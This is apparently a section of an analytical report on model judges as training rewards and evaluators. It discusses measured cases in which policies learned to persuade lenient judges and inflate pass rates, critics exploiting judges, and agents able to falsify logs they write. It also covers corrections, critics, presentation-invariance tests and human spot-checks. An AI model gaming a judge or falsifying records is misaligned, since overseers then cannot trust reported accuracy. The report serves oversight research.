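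An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct the score:

accuracy = (share accepted − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

But the judge's error rates have to be measured on the answers under evaluation. Zhou's judge had a true-positive rate of 96.4% and a false-positive rate of 65.1% before the policy trained against it. After training, the judge accepted 92% of answers. Correcting that figure with the old rates would give an accuracy of 85%, but the true accuracy was 20%. A judge's published error rates are therefore of little use once a developer has optimised a system against it.

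A judge's general leniency matters less when a developer uses it to pick the best of several answers to one question, because explanations that raise every answer's score by the same amount don't change the ranking. The harm comes when some explanations are more persuasive than others, such as when a wrong answer has an unusually good argument. Adding candidates makes both such an answer and a right one more likely to appear.

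A judge's discriminability across a whole test set can also be a poor guide to how well it picks the best of several answers. In Zhou's code experiment, the smallest Qwen model accepted 44.5% of its own wrong programs and, by calculation, about 88% of its right ones, which gives a respectable d′ of 1.3. Yet using it to pick one of 16 programs for each problem hardly raised the pass rate. Much of the d′ probably came from telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help when all 16 programs answer the same problem. For some problems, none of the 16 may have been right.

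Developers also use a judge's acceptance to filter data for later training. At the rates in the first column, filtering raises the correct share of the data from 30% to 36%, so nearly two thirds of the data the judge accepts is still wrong.

As with selection, a judge's errors harm training through differences in its verdicts, because the algorithm compares answers within a group. Unlike selection, training carries whatever worked on one question over to the next, so the judge's error rates get worse as it is used. The training signal also weakens as the judge comes to accept most answers. If a judge accepts 92% of answers independently, about half of all groups of eight contain only accepted answers, and the policy learns nothing from those groups. At 63% acceptance, fewer than 3% of groups contain only accepted answers.

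To a developer who has only the judge's scores, a system with an inflated benchmark score looks good, and a training run that has gone wrong looks like it is going very well. The rising pass rate in Zhou's runs would have looked like clear evidence of success if Zhou hadn't set aside the correct answers.

### When the judge is weaker than the model it supervises

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider it natural for a laboratory to use its previous model as the judge when it trains the next one. They also provide the clearest laboratory report of a policy persuading such a judge, though this happened in research runs on mathematics, not in training a product.

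When the policy is strong, most accepted answers are right even if the judge misses many mistakes. If 90% of the policy's answers are right and the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the average rates for image questions, 92% of the accepted answers are right, with or without explanations. That is only two percentage points better than accepting every answer. The judge still accepts about 58 of every 100 wrong answers without explanations and 70 with them. The true rates could be higher, because the mistakes a strong model still makes may be the ones a weaker judge finds hardest to see.

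Zhou concludes that this kind of judging is structurally unsafe. In Zhou's account, a judge's own error rate limits its false acceptances if it commits to an answer of its own, but nothing limits them if it scores the candidate directly. Some of Zhou's results fit this well. When three sizes of Qwen model served as both policy and judge, the judge that started with the lowest false positive rate, 44%, ended with the highest, 93%. When Zhou extended the training to five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy didn't clearly improve, so the process showed no sign of correcting itself.

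But the error rate can be low even without a guaranteed limit. When the policy was usually right, training had little to exploit. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, a Qwen policy was right 89% of the time, and the judge's pass rate stayed 4 points below the policy's accuracy. Inflation was also weaker when Llama 3.1 8B judged itself, since it accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start. "Structurally unsafe" is fair as a statement about guarantees, but the outcome of a particular run depends on how often the policy is wrong and how strict and discerning the judge is.

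A judge that commits to its own answer first is hard to persuade, but this guarantee also becomes less useful as the policy gets stronger, because the judge may hold the policy back. The judge that Kenton and colleagues used could solve about 67% of the problems. If it rewarded the policy only for matching its answers, and its mistakes were consistent, the policy could earn the most reward by learning to reproduce those mistakes. It would then be right about 67% of the time, whereas the same group's policy reached 74.7% with a critic. If the judge's mistakes were scattered instead, the right answer would still be the best guess at what the judge would say, and the policy could surpass the judge.

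Kenton and colleagues are more hopeful. They agree that a policy will exploit a judge that works alone, so they propose giving the judge a critic that improves along with the policy. Because the same model writes both the answer and the criticism, a better policy should also be a better critic. The gains from their critic support this view.

This supports the method only for a small gap in ability, since the policy's accuracy ended only about 8 points above the judge's own. Nobody has shown that the method works when the judge can solve almost none of the problems. The method needed word limits to keep the critic from exploiting the judge. Kenton and colleagues also found that a critic could learn from true labels how to convince the judge, but only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy and too hard to change. A judge that hardly responds to good criticism hinders this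 approach as much as one that accepts bad criticism.

The main question is whether true criticism keeps its advantage over false criticism as the policy becomes stronger relative to the judge. An honest critic can win when it can reduce the dispute to something the judge can check, such as one line of arithmetic. If the judge cannot check the decisive point, a true objection and an invented one may look the same. On present evidence, a lone judge that scores candidates directly is a bad reward for problems the policy mostly fails, and a critic is worth adding when the judge is only somewhat weaker than the policy. For a much stronger policy, it is still a prediction that true criticism will keep its advantage, or that it will lose it.

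### Work with no answer to match

Many of the tasks for which laboratories most want model judges have no single right answer, so responses can't be graded by exact match. Kenton and colleagues list summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values as examples.

One option is to replace the general question of whether a paper is good science with narrower ones. For *Into the Unknown*, ten scientists proposed follow-up directions to their own papers and stated the conditions that a good paper would have to meet. A model turned these conditions into lists of specific questions, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. The judge then had to decide whether the work was honest, complete and up to the scientist's standard. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) explains that the judge had to justify each answer and point to the evidence for it, and that it graded every paper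 four times.

The agents spent 1,943 hours on the 135 papers, and the judge spent 63 hours checking them, or about 28 minutes per paper. The scientists' knowledge of what could go wrong was harder to supply. A list like this covers only the failures that an expert thought of beforehand, and a policy trained against it would be rewarded for finding the others.

The logs are better evidence than the paper because they record what the code did, but the agent works in the same directory and could falsify them as easily as it could write a false sentence in the paper. A record that the computing environment writes and the agent can't alter would be much more reliable, but it still wouldn't show whether the agent had chosen a sensible experiment.

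Developers can also measure persuasion without knowing the right answer. Yang and colleagues propose that a model reviewer's scores shouldn't systematically rise when only the presentation of a paper changes. An evaluator can test this with two versions of the same work. The test is necessary but not sufficient, since a judge that gave every paper a 6 would pass. Clear writing may also deserve some credit, so the acceptable change isn't exactly zero. Still, this is one of the few measurements that work as well for an essay or a research plan as for an arithmetic problem.

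Human checks remain the main way to find out whether accepted work is any good. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI graded six models on tasks from its own work and that none met the standard it expects of employees. People can't grade everything this way, but a random sample is enough. If experts check 100 randomly chosen answers that a judge has accepted and find 36 good ones, the true share of good answers is probably between about 27% and 46%. That range is narrow enough to show that the judge's pass rate should not be taken for accuracy.

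The sample that experts check has to include ordinary acceptances, because a sample of only the cases a judge flags as doubtful will miss the arguments that convinced it completely. Experts should also repeat the check during training, on the policy's latest answers. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google advises comparing judges with human experts using measures that correct for chance agreement. Google also suggests using agreement between different models to spot problems without immediate human review. That would catch a fault specific to one judge, but it would miss an argument that persuades both models, because they would still agree.

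Experts can be persuaded too. The human judges in the debate experiments changed their minds after reading arguments, and a reader of Epoch's model-written reports could easily have missed the reruns. The experts found them because they had access to the transcripts and time to go through them.
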